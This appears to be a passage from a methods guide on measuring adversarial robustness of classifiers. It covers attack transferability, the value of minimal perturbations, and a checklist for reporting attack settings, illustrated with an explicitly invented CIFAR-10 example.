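Attacks can transfer well when the changes are larger. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute classifier on 100 PDF files labelled by the target classifier, then changed each malicious file as much as the limit allowed. These files got past the target almost as often as files designed with full knowledge of it.

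*Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes that minimal perturbations are sometimes not worth evaluating, since rounding can undo them even on the attacked model. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict what a real attacker could achieve. But an image just past a model's boundary is the right one for measuring where that boundary lies, provided nobody presents its distance as the change an attacker would need in practice.

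### What to report

Carlini and colleagues ask for every attack setting and an account of how the researchers chose it. For an unprojected attack, readers need the following to interpret or repeat a measurement:

- **Norm.** State the norm of the distance and the type of step.
- **Input scale.** Give the range of the pixel values, say whether normalisation happens inside the model, and say whether the distances apply to rounded images.
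- **Step size α and step cap T.** Include the loss, the starting point, the number of runs per image and any bisection. Say whether halving α changed the distances.
- **Failures.** Give the number of images that still had the correct label after T steps, separately from those that the classifier got wrong at the start.
- **Median.** Count clean errors as zero and rank failures above every measured size. Add a mean only if the attack succeeded on every image that the classifier had labelled correctly.
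- **Curve.** Plot robust accuracy from a budget of zero, where it equals clean accuracy, until it reaches zero or the attack's reach. Mark the usual budgets.

For an invented CIFAR-10 model, the text beside the curve might read: "We used 1,000 test images, on which the model's clean accuracy is 90%. The attack was one run of sign steps on the cross-entropy loss, starting from the original image, with α = 1/255 and T = 500. It failed on 3 images. We measured L∞ distance after rounding, on pixels from 0 to 1. The median distance is at most 11/255, and robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 62%."
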